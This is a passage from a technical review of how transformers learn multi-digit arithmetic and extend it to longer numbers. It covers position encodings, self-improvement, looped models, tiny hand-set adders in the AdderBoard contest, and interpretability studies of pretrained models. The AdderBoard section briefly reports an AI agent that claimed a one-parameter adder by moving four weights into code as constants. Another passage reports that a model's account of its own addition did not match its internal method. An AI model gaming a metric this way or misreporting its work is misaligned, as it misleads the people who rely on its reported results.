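| Many numbers, coupling and running totals | 10 numbers, 10 digits | 30 numbers, 30 digits | at least 90.0% | Median of 6 runs |
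| Multiplication, Abacus, looped | 15 × 15 digits | 15 × 15 digits | nearly 100% | Trained lengths only |
| Multiplication, coupling and written steps | 10 × 10 digits | 20 × 15 digits | at least 78.55% | Median of 4 runs |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because some come from the best of ten runs and others are medians, which can be high even if almost half the runs fail. The averages for Abacus embeddings also include easier cases, such as a 21-digit number plus a 3-digit one. Even so, position coupling and Abacus embeddings typically extended addition to numbers six or seven times as long as those in training, while hints with FIRE reached 2.5 times the training length in the best run.

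Long carry chains are rare in random tests even at these lengths. A carry passes through five or more columns in fewer than one in 1,000 random 200-digit sums. A model that works like the KAIST team's construction would handle such chains easily, but random tests provide little evidence of whether a trained model does.

### Do the labels give away the algorithm?

One could object that these encodings solve part of the problem for the model. A child learning long addition has to learn to line up the units column, but here the researchers align the digits, and they usually choose the digit order and padding too.

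The objection is right about alignment. Ordinary models seem to fail on longer numbers mainly because they don't match up corresponding digits correctly. Copying a number involves no digit sums or carries, but the KAIST team's models without shared labels still failed to copy numbers longer than those in training. With shared labels, models trained on numbers of up to 40 digits could copy numbers of 300 digits. McLeish and colleagues found a similar benefit in a task that combines two rows of zeros and ones place by place, which also involves no carries.

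The arithmetic that remains is the same at every length, and short sums already contain all 200 digit rules. The random starting numbers also ensure that the model has already seen every label in a long sum. But it has not seen so many labels together, and it has to pick out the right digits from many more tokens.

Given the labels, the model still has to learn from examples alone how to add digits, recognise a carry, move on by one column after each digit, and stop at the right point. The many failed runs with hints show that training can miss a solution that works on longer numbers even when the columns are marked. Success with these encodings is good evidence that a transformer can learn a column rule and apply it hundreds of times in a row, but not that it can discover the columns for itself.

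Assigning the labels also requires knowing the structure of the task in advance, as the KAIST team acknowledges. In a general-purpose language model, Abacus embeddings would require a separate token for each digit and reversed digits in every number. McLeish and colleagues showed that the embeddings still improve addition when combined with FIRE or rotary encoding, but they didn't train any of these models on ordinary text.

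## Can addition and multiplication extend to longer numbers by other means?

Position coupling and Abacus embeddings mark which digits share a decimal place, which let models add numbers six or seven times as long as those in training. Other researchers have left decimal places unmarked and instead used aids such as training data at the longer length, more computation for longer inputs, or written steps.

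### Adding a few long examples

With relative position encodings, the encoders that Jelassi and colleagues trained on 5-digit sums could also do 15-digit sums, but the method failed for multiplication. Models trained to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three digits got nearly every product right at the lengths they were trained on, but none when one factor had six digits. Even with one-digit or two-digit multipliers, the best model got only 17% of products right when the other factor had six digits and none when it had seven.

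The researchers then tried "train set priming", which means mixing a few long examples into the training set from the start. When 50 of the 5,000 training examples used 35-digit numbers, the model got close to 100% of products right at both 5 and 35 digits. With fewer than 25 such examples, it didn't learn the longer products. A model already trained on five-digit numbers needed 1,000 long examples to learn the longer products, and it lost its ability to multiply five-digit numbers.

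The model probably saw many more than 50 long products. The training procedure draws a new three-digit factor each time, so the 50 examples seem to be 50 long factors. These factors came up 75,000 times during training, which would give tens of thousands of different products.

Priming also teaches a model only the lengths it includes, not a rule that works at any length. A model primed at 35 digits couldn't multiply numbers of the lengths in between, and one primed at even lengths learned only even lengths. Priming at every length from 6 to 35 gave over 95% accuracy at each length and took only 500 examples, a tenth of the training set.

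### Training on the model's own answers

Priming requires correct answers to long problems. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) had the model generate these answers itself. Their six-layer model has 14 million parameters and no position encoding. It first trains on 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written with the digits reversed, and is given no correct answers for longer sums. It then answers 50,000 sums of 17-digit numbers, adds those answers to its training data, and trains a little more before moving on to 18 digits. By repeating this process, the model learned to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

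The method relies on models often being right one digit beyond their range, even if they fail further out. Wrong answers from one round can become training data for the next and make its answers worse. In reversed addition, errors were rare enough that the researchers didn't have to remove any. With the highest digit first, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds, and multiplication barely got past the original lengths.

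Lee and colleagues stopped the errors from building up with two filters, neither of which needs the correct answers. One discards any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. Wrong answers are often too short because the model leaves out digits or whole steps. Correct answers differ in length by at most one digit, because all the new problems in a round have the same number of digits.

The other filter is a majority vote among five models that started from different random seeds. An answer enters the training data only if at least four models agree on it. For products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. A wrong answer can still pass if at least four models make the same mistake.

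With the length filter, a model that writes the highest digit first went from 10 digits to 70 in 60 rounds, with over 98% accuracy. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had found that models doing plain addition in this order failed on numbers only a few digits longer than those in training. The two results are compatible because each round of self-improvement adds just one digit.

For multiplication, the model wrote out the steps of long multiplication and started with factors of up to five digits. Going straight to six-digit factors failed, so the researchers lengthened one factor at a time, starting with 6 × 1 and 1 × 6 digits. After seven rounds, accuracy on products of two six-digit numbers was 13.7% without filters and nearly perfect with both filters. With both filters, accuracy was also nearly perfect on nine-digit factors after 31 rounds. A faster schedule reached ten digits in 19 rounds.

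### Borrowing length from a related task

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) included long examples of other tasks in the training data, but no long sums. They trained six-layer models with rotary position encoding on reversed addition of numbers of up to 16 digits and, at the same time, on related tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits. In one experiment, the related task was reversed subtraction. Another experiment used two tasks that each cover half of addition. One was adding every column mod 10 without carries, and the other was marking the columns where a carry occurs.

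Models trained only on addition failed beyond 16 digits. When models also trained on a related task, the best of five runs often handled sums as long as that task's examples, but accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits. Results varied widely with the starting weights. Even within a single run, accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell during training.

Addition didn't improve beyond 16 digits when the second task was to copy the first of two long numbers, so long inputs alone weren't enough. Unlike copying, column sums and subtraction require pairing the digits of the two numbers, so the models may learn from these tasks how to find the two digits of a column in long numbers.

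Cai and colleagues also found signs that the tasks share attention heads. They ablated each head in turn and compared how much addition and subtraction depended on it. The more similar the two patterns of dependence were, the closer the model's accuracy on long sums came to its accuracy on long subtractions. They found no such relationship with the copying task. This is a correlation across stages of training, so it doesn't prove that sharing heads causes the transfer.

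### Repeating a block for longer numbers

The looped models with Abacus embeddings ran their block of layers a fixed number of times. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) instead matched the number of passes to the length of the input, using n passes to add two n-digit binary numbers. This removes the limit that fixed depth places on column-by-column addition, because if each pass moves a carry by one column, there are always enough passes for the longest chain of carries. After training on numbers with fewer than 20 digits, these models did better on longer sums than ordinary next-token transformers.

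The model also has to stop at the right time, because too few passes can leave a carry unfinished and extra passes can change a correct answer. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of choosing the number of passes during training, with 32 runs for addition. The models repeat a three-layer block with input injection. In the learned version, an extra output gives the probability of stopping after each pass. The model draws a stopping point at random from these probabilities, and a low loss at that point makes the same choice more likely.

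The table shows average accuracy on binary sums of 20 to 60 digits:

| Passes during training | With the method's own stopping rule | With the best stopping point | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 17.8% | 34.2% | 7.4 points |
| n | 14.3% | 22.1% | 9.9 points |
| n, plus or minus up to 5 at random | 29.6% | 30.9% | 5.9 points |
| Learned | 39.2% | 45.0% | 2.7 points |

The third column counts a sum as solved if any number of passes up to n + 2 gives the right answer. Choosing the number of passes this way requires knowing the answer, but it shows whether the model ever reaches it. The spread is the standard deviation of these figures across runs.

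Random stopping points make the model's answer less likely to change from one pass to the next, because the model has to be right after several neighbouring numbers of passes. They don't guarantee that it learns a method that works on longer inputs. In a copying task, runs with learned stopping were more alike but less accurate than runs that matched the number of passes to the input's length.

Even for addition, average accuracy with learned stopping and the best stopping point stayed above 90% only up to 30 digits. Some runs with fixed schedules did much better than the average for those schedules, so the architecture can handle longer numbers than it usually learns to. An ordinary 60-layer transformer failed on numbers slightly longer than those it was trained on, so a large amount of computation isn't enough by itself.

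*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also made computation grow with length, but by passing the model's final internal state at each token to the next. Two versions trained on up to 40 bits made no errors in judging whether 256-bit strings contained an odd number of 1s. The method failed on addition, however. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, all versions got only 15% to 17% of the answer tokens right at 32 digits, even when given the correct earlier digits. An ordinary transformer did about as well. The extra computation may not have helped because addition requires the model to go back and find the two digits in matching positions, while the odd-or-even task needs only a running result and the current bit.

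### Writing out every step

A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. After each step, the tape is a copy of the previous one with a small change. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, trained transformers to write out calculations in this style. For 4324 + 139, the model writes:

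| Written step | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 432e+13j(1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1 |
| 43c+1d(0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| 4d+b(0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e+^(0,4463) | 4 and no second digit |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the pair to add. The brackets contain the carry and the answer so far. Each step removes the digits the model has just added, so the next pair is always at the end of the two remaining numbers. This format aligns the digits in the text itself and, unlike index hints, needs only ten letters for numbers of any length.

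The model must also copy long strings reliably. To help it do so, Hou and colleagues used a position encoding called Hard-ALiBi, in which six of the 16 heads in each layer attend only to the nearest one to six tokens, while the others attend to all tokens but get no position information. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, their 12-layer model got 98% of 100-digit sums right. With the same increase in length, models multiplied numbers by one-digit and three-digit factors with 97% accuracy. Accuracy on longer sums still varied considerably across five random seeds, though less than with index hints and FIRE.

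Writing out these steps takes roughly 15,000 tokens for a 100-digit sum in the format above. Someone also has to work out the procedure beforehand and include it in the training examples, so the model learns to carry out a known algorithm. But the format isn't limited to arithmetic. The researchers also trained models to imitate randomly chosen Turing machines, and the models worked on inputs about twice as long as those in training.

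### A network that reads only its neighbours

In February 2026, Wei argued in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* that attention itself is the problem, because a model that can connect any two positions may learn patterns that hold only at the trained lengths. His network has no attention. Like his multiplication automaton, it repeats one local rule and rounds the results, and it stops when nothing changes.

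The network has 99 parameters and was trained on 16-bit binary numbers. Wei reports 100% accuracy at every length tested, up to a million bits. Adding two random million-bit numbers took 22 steps, but adding 1 to a number made entirely of 1s, which sends a carry through every column, took 1,000,001 steps.

As in his multiplication experiments, the network has a much easier task than a transformer that reads a line of text. Both bits of a column arrive in the same cell, so the numbers are already aligned, and the network is given the correct result of each local step during training. In binary, two bits and an incoming carry have only eight combinations.

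Unlike a transformer, it also can't fetch information from a distant position in one step, an ability Wei accepts is useful for language, and the number of steps it needs grows with the longest carry chain. His result is strong evidence that a network can repeat a local rule over very long distances, but it doesn't show whether a network can find the columns by itself.

### What takes the place of aligned positions?

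| Method | Task | Trained on | Reached | Accuracy | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priming | Multiplication by up to 3 digits | 5 digits, plus 50 examples at 35 | 35 digits | Nearly 100% | Correct long examples |
| Self-improvement | Addition, units first | 16 digits | 100 digits | Nearly 100% | The model's own long examples |
| Self-improvement | Addition, highest digit first | 10 digits | 70 digits | Over 98% | The model's own filtered examples |
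| Self-improvement | Multiplication | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | Nearly 100% | Filtered examples and written steps |
| Related task | Addition, units first | 16 digits | About 32 digits | Varies between runs | Long examples of another task |
| Looping, learned stopping | Binary addition | 19 digits | 30 digits | At least 90% with the best stopping point | More computation |
| Turing programs | Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% | Written steps |
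| Turing programs | Multiplication by 1 or 3 digits | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% | Written steps |
| Local network | Binary addition | 16 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 100% | Aligned input and supervised local steps |

Digit-aligned positions aren't necessary for adding long numbers, since self-improvement reached 100 digits without any position encoding. But most of these methods still show the model which digits belong together in longer numbers, either through long examples or by marking the digits in the text. The looped transformers of Kuo and colleagues had neither help, and they gained the least length on average. Multiplication remains harder to extend than addition. When both factors grew, self-improvement only doubled their length, even with written steps.

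## How small can an adder be, and how can exactness be checked?

Wei's local network adds with 99 parameters, but it has no attention and receives its columns already aligned. In AdderBoard, a public contest run by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, entrants try to find the transformer with the fewest parameters that can add two 10-digit numbers. Some entries are so small that a person can follow what every weight does, but passing the contest's test is weak evidence that a model adds every pair of numbers correctly.

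### The contest and its records

Papailiopoulos first gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the same prompt to train the smallest transformer that could do the task with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. For comparison, the model that Lee and colleagues trained on three-digit sums has 10.6 million. Other contestants, many also using coding agents, soon produced much smaller transformers.

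An entry must use self-attention and write its answer one token at a time. The code that runs the model must be generic enough to work with other weights on another task, so it can't pair up digits or keep track of carries itself. Contestants may reverse the digits and add fixed separators. To qualify, a model must get at least 99% of 10,000 random questions right. The checking program also tests ten edge cases, including the longest carry chains.

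The contest has one category for weights that a general-purpose training algorithm finds and another for weights that people set by hand:

| Entry | Weights | Parameters | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first entry | Trained | 6,080 | 100% |
| Codex, first entry | Trained | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Trained record in April 2026 | Trained | 62 | 100% |
| Zarechnev, March 2026 | Trained | 57 | 100% |
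| Hand-set record in April 2026 | Set by hand | 10 | 100% |
| Ganesan, October 2026 | Set by an AI agent | 5 | 100% |

The table of 16 April 2026 doesn't include the 57-parameter model. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) gives the previous hand-set record as 6 parameters by a disputed count and 10 by a strict one. He submitted the 5-parameter model to the contest but doesn't report whether Papailiopoulos accepted it.

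At this size, the ranking depends heavily on what counts as a parameter. AdderBoard counts a value once even if the model uses it in many places, and doesn't count fixed sinusoidal position encodings. One contestant's hand-set design, *TinyAdder*, has versions with 95, 36 and 9 parameters. The first count includes every nonzero weight, and the second leaves out direct copies and repeated values. The contestant admits that the third is "pushing the rules". Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a rival contest that also counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers.

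Ganesan's AI agents exploited the same ambiguity. After one agent had reached five parameters, an agent in the next session claimed a one-parameter model within two and a half minutes. It had moved four of the weights into the program as constants, and under a stricter count that included them, the model still had five parameters.

### Two designs with hand-set weights

The five-parameter model has one layer with two heads. Both numbers start with the units digit, and each is followed by a 0, so each takes up 11 places. The position encoding repeats every 11 tokens, which gives the digits of a column the same label, as position coupling does. To write each answer digit, the model goes through four steps:

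1. The first head averages the two question digits in the column it has to answer. Doubling the average gives their sum.
2. The second head reads the column just answered and computes (s − o)/3, where s is the sum of that column's question digits and o is the digit written there.
3. A steep S-shaped function compares this result with 1.5. If the column produced a carry, s − o is 9 or 10, so the result is at least 3. Otherwise s − o is 0 or −1, and the result is at most 0.
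4. The output stage adds the carry to the digit sum and turns a clock with ten marks by that amount. The digit where it stops gets the highest score.

For 555 + 448, the units sum to 13, which is 3 on the clock. For the tens, the second head gets (13 − 3)/3 ≈ 3.3, so there is a carry, and the tens come to 9 + 1 = 10, which is 0 on the clock. For the hundreds, it gets (9 − 0)/3 = 3, so they also receive a carry and become 0. Both thousands digits are 0, so the carry from the hundreds makes the thousands digit of the answer 1.

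The KAIST team's one-layer proof for position coupling uses the same carry check. The five parameters are the angle between two marks on the clock, the sharpness of the attention, the steepness and threshold of the carry function, and the factor of 2. Ganesan's description doesn't explain how the written digit is subtracted, when a plain average would add it.

The 36-parameter version of *TinyAdder* works differently because it writes the highest digit first. According to *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, it represents the rest of the sum as a single number. ALiBi's distance penalty reduces a digit's weight tenfold with each step, which supplies the powers of ten. Attention then adds the weighted question digits and subtracts the weighted answer digits already written. For 47 + 38, the model starts with 85 and picks the digit that, with a half added, is closest to 8.5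 tens. That digit is 8, and 5 remains after the model writes it.

This model doesn't compute carries separately, because adding the weighted digits already includes them. This method requires more numerical precision, so the model uses 64-bit numbers. The usual 32-bit ones hold about seven decimal digits, too few for an 11-digit sum. The model's encoding is an extreme version of the place-value code that Quirke and colleagues suspect in their longest trained adders.

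### The 57-parameter trained model

The smallest trained model is from *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), which credits the AI model Claude as co-author. This model also writes the units first. It has one layer, one head and a residual stream of only five numbers, two for the digit and three for its position. Digits in the same column of both addends and the answer share a position, so this model doesn't have to learn which digits line up either.

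Most of the reduction in parameters comes from reusing weights. Three parameters place all ten digits along an arc of a circle. One matrix with ten entries prepares the digits for attention, forms the second half of the MLP and helps score the possible answer digits. The MLP has two hidden units, and a version with one hidden unit failed.

Zarechnev started with another contestant's 242-parameter design and reduced it in twelve steps. After each step, he examined the trained weights, removed parts the model didn't use, and merged parts that had become nearly equal. Some of these changes had failed in larger versions. For example, making the three normalization steps share weights lowered accuracy to 61.5% when the residual stream had six numbers, but it worked with five.

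Training starts with short numbers, and at first 80% of the examples are chosen to contain many carries. This share falls steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000. The 57-parameter model began to get whole sums right at about step 44,000, and training took about five minutes. An earlier version of the curriculum removed the carry-heavy examples once the model got more than 90% of digits right. Accuracy then dropped, the examples came back, and the cycle kept repeating.

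According to Zarechnev, the new curriculum raised the share of random seeds that succeed from about 10% (about one in ten, with a 75-parameter model) to 100% (three out of three, with a 74-parameter model). Three out of three is compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The curriculum very probably helped, but it may not work every time. Zarechnev's code page, *MicroAdder*, published under the user name evindor, lists only one successful seed for the 57-parameter model. On that page, Zarechnev calls the report a weekend project and "not a real scientific paper".

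It is also unclear how the model handles carries. The report's introduction argues that a one-layer model can't use its earlier answer digits and must predict carries from the question alone. But the model writes the units digit first, so the lower answer digits are already in its input when it writes each higher one. Later in the report, Zarechnev writes that reusing the weights led the model to learn a different method, in which carries pass through the written digits. The second account fits the units-first format better, but he reports no ablation or patching experiment to confirm it.

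### What weights can express and what training finds

A hand-set model proves that an architecture can represent addition, but not that training would find those weights. Zarechnev uses the term "discoverability gap" for the difference between what an architecture can represent and what training can find. He compared his trained 57-parameter model with hand-set models of 36 to 40 parameters and put the ratio at 1.43. With the later hand-set records of 10 and 5 parameters, the ratio is about 6 or 11.

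Training is unlikely to find the 36-parameter design, according to its designer. Its output scores are so large that training would probably become unstable, and hardly anyone trains in double precision. A very steep carry function like the one in Ganesan's model also makes training difficult, because it is almost flat on both sides of its threshold. A small change to the weights therefore barely changes the output, which gives little indication of how to adjust them.

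The ratio reflects human design as well as training, though. People chose the shared positions, the circular arc and the reused matrix in the trained model, and they found these ways to save parameters by studying earlier models. The smallest model that can be trained has also shrunk as methods improved. Papailiopoulos reports that several researchers saw accuracy collapse below about 800 parameters. That limit must have come from the designs and training methods of the time, because later contestants trained accurate models with less than a tenth as many.

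### What a perfect score shows

A model can pass the 99% threshold despite a systematic error. Liu (2026) pointed out in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that a model could pass by using only three neighbouring columns, weighted 1, 0.1 and 0.01. He estimated that such a model would be 99.5% accurate and fail only when there are three carries in a row.

That figure appears to be the accuracy per digit. A column's carry goes wrong if the two columns below it each sum to 9 and the next one down sums to 10 or more, which has a probability of 0.45% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45). A ten-digit question has eight places where this pattern can start, so about 3.6% of whole answers would be wrong and the model would fail the test. If it could read one more column, only about 0.3% of answers would be wrong, and it would pass easily even though it got every sum with a longer carry chain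 wrong.

A perfect score rules out such a short reach, but not a somewhat longer one. The table shows how many long chains a test of random ten-digit sums contains on average:

| Columns summing to 9 that the carry passes through | 10,000 questions | 1 million questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32 | 3,150 |
| 5 or more | 0.2 | 23 |
| 7 or more | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| All 9 above the units | 0.0000045 | 0.00045 |

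A chain like the one in the last row has a probability of 0.45 × 10⁻⁹, so a million random questions have only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of including one. The contest's ten edge cases include the longest chains, but they are too few to affect whether a model reaches 99%.

Random testing puts an upper bound on the average error rate. A model that gets a fraction p of all questions wrong has probability (1 − p)ᴺ of answering N random questions correctly. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so a model that answers a million random questions correctly has, at 95% confidence, an error rate of at most about 3 in a million. Quirke and colleagues report 3.69 per million, which matches a two-sided interval. After 10,000 correct answers, the bound is about 3 in 10,000.

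There are 10²⁰ possible questions, so an error rate of 3 in a million would allow 300 trillion wrong answers. All 45 billion sums with the longest possible carry chain could be among them. Testing every question would take about 3,000 years at a billion per second.

### How many examples would be enough?

A small set of well-chosen questions might replace the full test. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies when this is possible. It calls a set of questions with correct answers a certificate if every model of a given kind that answers them all correctly must answer every other question correctly too. Whether a small certificate exists therefore depends on which models that kind includes.

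The theorem is about idealised transformers that read n bits and answer yes or no. For any function that a transformer of some fixed design can compute, certifying that function among slightly larger transformers takes up to 2ⁿ examples, which is every possible input. The larger transformers have one more attention head in the last layer and six more numbers in the residual stream.

The proof constructs models called deceivers. In each one, the extra head recognises one pattern in the input and forces a wrong answer there, leaving all other answers correct. There is a deceiver for each pattern, and no two make the same mistake, so each question can expose only one. Among the original, smaller transformers, some of the same functions have certificates that grow only polynomially with n. For threshold circuits, whose gates compare a weighted sum with a limit, a single extra gate is enough to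 cause the jump in certificate size.

A certificate still needs exponentially many examples even if the model is allowed to make mistakes on a number of inputs that grows only polynomially with n. Much smaller certificates can guarantee a fixed error rate, such as one in a million, but the number of mistakes this rate allows doubles with each additional input bit.

The theorem shows that deceivers exist, not that training produces them. To see whether it does, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. The models also received the correct carries and intermediate sums during training. At each of three lengths, 150 models passed two checks without an error. Each check used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers, with the correct sum and every version of it that has one wrong bit. The researchers then tested the models on the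 quarter of all pairs that they had held out:

| Bits per number | Models with errors | Median errors in those models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 of 150 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 of 150 | 5 |
| 12 | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

The errors were rare, and no two of the ten faulty 10-bit models shared a mistake. Someone who knew where the errors were could catch all ten models with ten questions, but someone who didn't would have to draw 3,010,601 of the roughly 3.1 million test questions at random for a 95% chance of doing so.

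These models only accept or reject sums instead of writing them, so their errors may differ from those of the adders described earlier. But the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce the property that makes certification hard, without anyone building in a flaw.

### Better tests and better explanations

Structured tests look for errors where they are most likely. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tried this by keeping only the questions about the correct sum and about sums with a wrong bit in one of the three highest places. In the 12-bit case, this cut the questions per pair from 14 to 4 and still kept 80% of the distinct errors. One faulty model made no errors on the questions they kept, so even testing all of those questions would not have exposed it.

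For decimal addition, a more systematic test could use the three labels 1, 0 and U (for a column that carries, doesn't carry, or depends on the column below). Ten columns can have 39,366 combinations of labels, if a units pair that sums to 9 counts as 0. With 25 questions for each combination, the test would have just under a million questions and cover carry chains of every length and position. It would catch failures on long chains that a random test of the same size would probably miss.

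Such a test assumes that a model treats all questions with the same labels alike. But a model could fail on particular digits, as Lee and colleagues' reversed adder did when its training data contained no 5 in the units place. Long carry chains are unlikely to explain all the errors in the binary experiment. In a 10-bit sum, about one pair in 2,000 sends a carry from the units through every other column, so a check with 20,000 pairs would include about ten such pairs.

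Circuit analysis can show whether the assumption is reasonable and where to look for errors. Quirke and Barez used their account of the one-layer adder to explain why it fails on a rare kind of sum that barely affects the average loss. When a circuit does resolve long chains of carries, as in the two-layer models that Quirke and colleagues tested with activation patching, we have reason to expect correct answers on chains that no test included. But patching and ablation experiments also use a sample of questions, so they could miss an extra head that makes a model answer wrongly only on certain questions and looks inactive on all others. They also leave parts of the network unexplained.

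A proof has to start from the weights and cover every input. The five-parameter model seems simple enough for one. If its heads read only the intended columns, each answer digit depends on the column's two digits, the two digits in the next lower column, and whether that lower column received a carry. A computer could check all 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 cases. The proof would also have to show that the small amounts of attention on other columns, together with rounding errors, can never change the result. Ganesan and Zarechnev both report test scores, not proofs of this kind.

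## How do pretrained language models do arithmetic?

Researchers have also studied the internals of pretrained language models, which learned arithmetic from general text. They used the same methods as for the small adders, mainly activation patching, ablation and linear probes, but arrived at different accounts of how these models add.

Many language models have a single token for every short number. Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, reads "36+59=" as four tokens and answers with one, "95". It produces both digits at once, so it doesn't have to compute the 9 before writing the 5, and it never writes out a carry chain. Most of the studies below use only questions with one-token answers, which avoids the hardest part of the small adders' task.

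### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the four basic operations in Llama 3 (with 8 and 70 billion parameters) and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The arithmetic questions use numbers from 0 to 300. They first used activation patching to find the components that affect the answer.

In Llama 3 8B, few attention heads matter for arithmetic, and addition needs only six. One head copies the first number to the position of "=", another copies the second number, and a third copies the operation sign. The MLPs at "=" then produce the answer, which a linear probe can read from layer 16 of 32 onward. The identified components account for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

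They then looked at single neurons, which are the values that an MLP computes between its two matrices. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, which can raise the scores of certain tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to perform each operation. One of them, in layer 24, is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, these include the correct answer, 158, and 30 other numbers.

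Together, many such rules can single out one number. Suppose a second neuron supports every result that ends in 8, and a third supports results from 130 to 160. Only 158 gets support from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics, because each rule is valid for some inputs, none computes the answer on its own, and they can act in any order.

The researchers sorted the rules into ranges, remainders, digit patterns (such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units), equal operands and, for division, small sets of results. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% fit at least one of these types. The criterion is fairly generous, because a neuron counts as a match if the rule covers more than 60% of the questions that activate it most, and there are many ranges and remainders to try.

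Two ablation experiments provide better evidence:

- **One type of rule at a time.** The researchers silenced all the neurons that follow one rule, such as those that respond to an even first number. On questions where the rule applies, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%. It fell less on other questions. Most answers stayed correct, as one would expect if other rules support them too.
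- **One question at a time.** For each question, the researchers silenced neurons whose rules fit its numbers and its result. This did much more damage than silencing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

Llama 3 8B had more matching neurons on average for questions it got wrong than for questions it got right, so a shortage of matching rules doesn't explain its errors. On the questions it got wrong, the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

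Nikankin and colleagues also examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training and found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. The rules built up gradually from step 23,000, the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000, and silencing them ruined accuracy at every stage.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied some of the same models and gave a more orderly account. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%, so the first two are far from exact.

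In all three models, the internal state at a number's token is close to a combination of a straight line and four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the line grows with the number. On a circle with period T, the number a is at the angle 2πa/T, which gives its remainder when divided by T. For 36, the four remainders are 0, 1, 6 and 36. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, which gives the account its name. This is the Fourier code of the modular adders with a line added.

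To add 59 to 36, the model would turn each circle by 59 marks. The circle with period 10 would then point to 5, and the circle with period 100 would point to 95. The model would not need a separate carry from the units to the tens, because the period-100 circle turns by the whole number. For 76 + 59 = 135, the period-100 circle would point to 35, and only the line would distinguish 135 from 35.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds in three steps:

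1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix of the sum.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

They tested the helix with activation patching. They changed the first number in a question, restored the original number's state at that token, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The real state raised it by 8.34. A reconstruction from the helix's nine components alone raised it by 7.21. The nine directions in which the states vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work.

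The evidence is weakest for step 2. The states at the last position come to resemble the helix of the sum, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the MLPs produce it from the helices of the two numbers. They suspect the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as in modular addition. The helix of the sum also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two. For some other tasks, including integer division, nine directions chosen without any theory worked better than the helix.

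### A rough sum and an exact last digit

Researchers have also traced a single sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They describe the model's internal state in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable property of the input or output. The calculation takes two paths:

- On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
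- On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. As on the helix, the carry isn't a separate step. The rough path can be off by as much as 4 and still lead to the right answer, because the nearest other numbers ending in 5, 85 and 105, are ten away from 95.

When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model described a different method, in which it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Yet the trace for 95 contained the same features as before, with no sign of the school method. Learning to explain addition from its training text didn't give the model access to how it actually adds.

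The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also works outside plain sums. In one text, the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is causal evidence for the exact path, but the researchers traced individual prompts, so the results don't show how often the model adds this way.

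### Separate neurons for each digit

The exact path treats the units digit separately from the rest of the number. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) tests for the same separation in every column. It studies Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using three-digit numbers with three-digit results. The main experiments contain no carries.

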